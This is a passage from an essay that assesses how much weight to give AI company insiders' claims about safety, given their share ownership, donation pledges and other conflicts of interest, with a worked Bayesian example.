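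Another Anthropic employee, commenting on the essay, said that the value of his shares had almost no effect on his decisions. He thought his friends, his secure job and the pleasure of being an insider influenced him much more. Somebody replied that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there, and experiments on self-serving bias suggest the same. The employee's point about other influences is a good one, but it is a reason to discount his opinion further, and an employee who sold every share would still have the same friends and job.

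Many insiders intend to give much of their wealth away. Amodei has written that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of theirs. An employee commenting on Carlsmith's essay said he had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. According to the comments, Anthropic matches donations of shares three to one for earlier employees, on up to half of their holdings, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter.

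These pledges are good evidence against simple greed, but they do less to remove the conflict of interest, because a donor also wants the shares to be worth more. Suppose an early employee plans to donate shares worth $1 million and the company adds $3 million. If a pause cut the share price by a tenth, and the company's contribution fell with it, her charities would lose $400,000. If she cares more about those charities than about her own comfort, she could find that harder to accept than a loss to herself.

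One commenter thought that people who judge whether a model is safe should own no shares in the company. Carlsmith considered paying them the same amount in cash. He worried that if safety staff took a pay cut, researchers who care about both safety and money would choose to work on capabilities. Equal pay in cash would avoid that problem, though highly paid employees could still fear losing their salaries.

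Leaving Anthropic cost Coxon money, because the company's first shares vest after six months and he left after four. He kept his OpenAI shares, which give him a stake in a rival, but he criticized both companies. Giving up the money is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

### How much the testimony should count

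Insiders can sincerely believe something because it is convenient, so we learn little by asking whether they mean what they say. It is more useful to ask whether their reasons could ever require them to do something they wouldn't like. An employee's reasons meet this test if she can say in advance what would make her quit, or what should make her company stop.

Karnofsky has partly explained what would make him stop. Speaking for himself, he said no level of capability alone would do it. If an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be involved. If he couldn't tell whether the AI was dangerous, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. That is reasonable, but uncertain cases are likely to be the most common, and in those cases a company could always justify continuing if its rivals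 were stubborn enough. Carlsmith says he would leave if the job kept him from writing freely or if he came to think that joining was a mistake, but he doesn't say what should make Anthropic drop out of the race.

It also matters whether the person giving a reason would accept it from a competitor. If "somebody else will build it" justifies Anthropic's work, it should justify OpenAI's too, unless an outsider can check that Anthropic is more careful. Karnofsky suggests judging a company by the whole record of its decisions, which anyone can do without trusting the people who work there.

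Simple arithmetic can show how much a conflict of interest weakens testimony. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a company lowers the total risk. A disinterested expert would have an 80 percent chance of saying so if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. For an employee with shares, the chances would be 95 percent and 70 percent. Hearing the expert say yes should raise the outsider's estimate from 50 to 80 percent, while hearing the employee say yes should raise it only to about 58 percent.

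With the same numbers, the estimate should fall to about 14 percent if the outsider picked one employee at random and that person said no, compared with 20 percent if the expert said no. Testimony against a person's own interest, such as Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan, therefore deserves extra weight. But nobody picked Coxon at random. If 5 percent of employees would object even at a company that lowered the risk, a company the size of Anthropic, which has 5,567 employees on LinkedIn, would have about 280 objectors, and one of them could easily resign in public.
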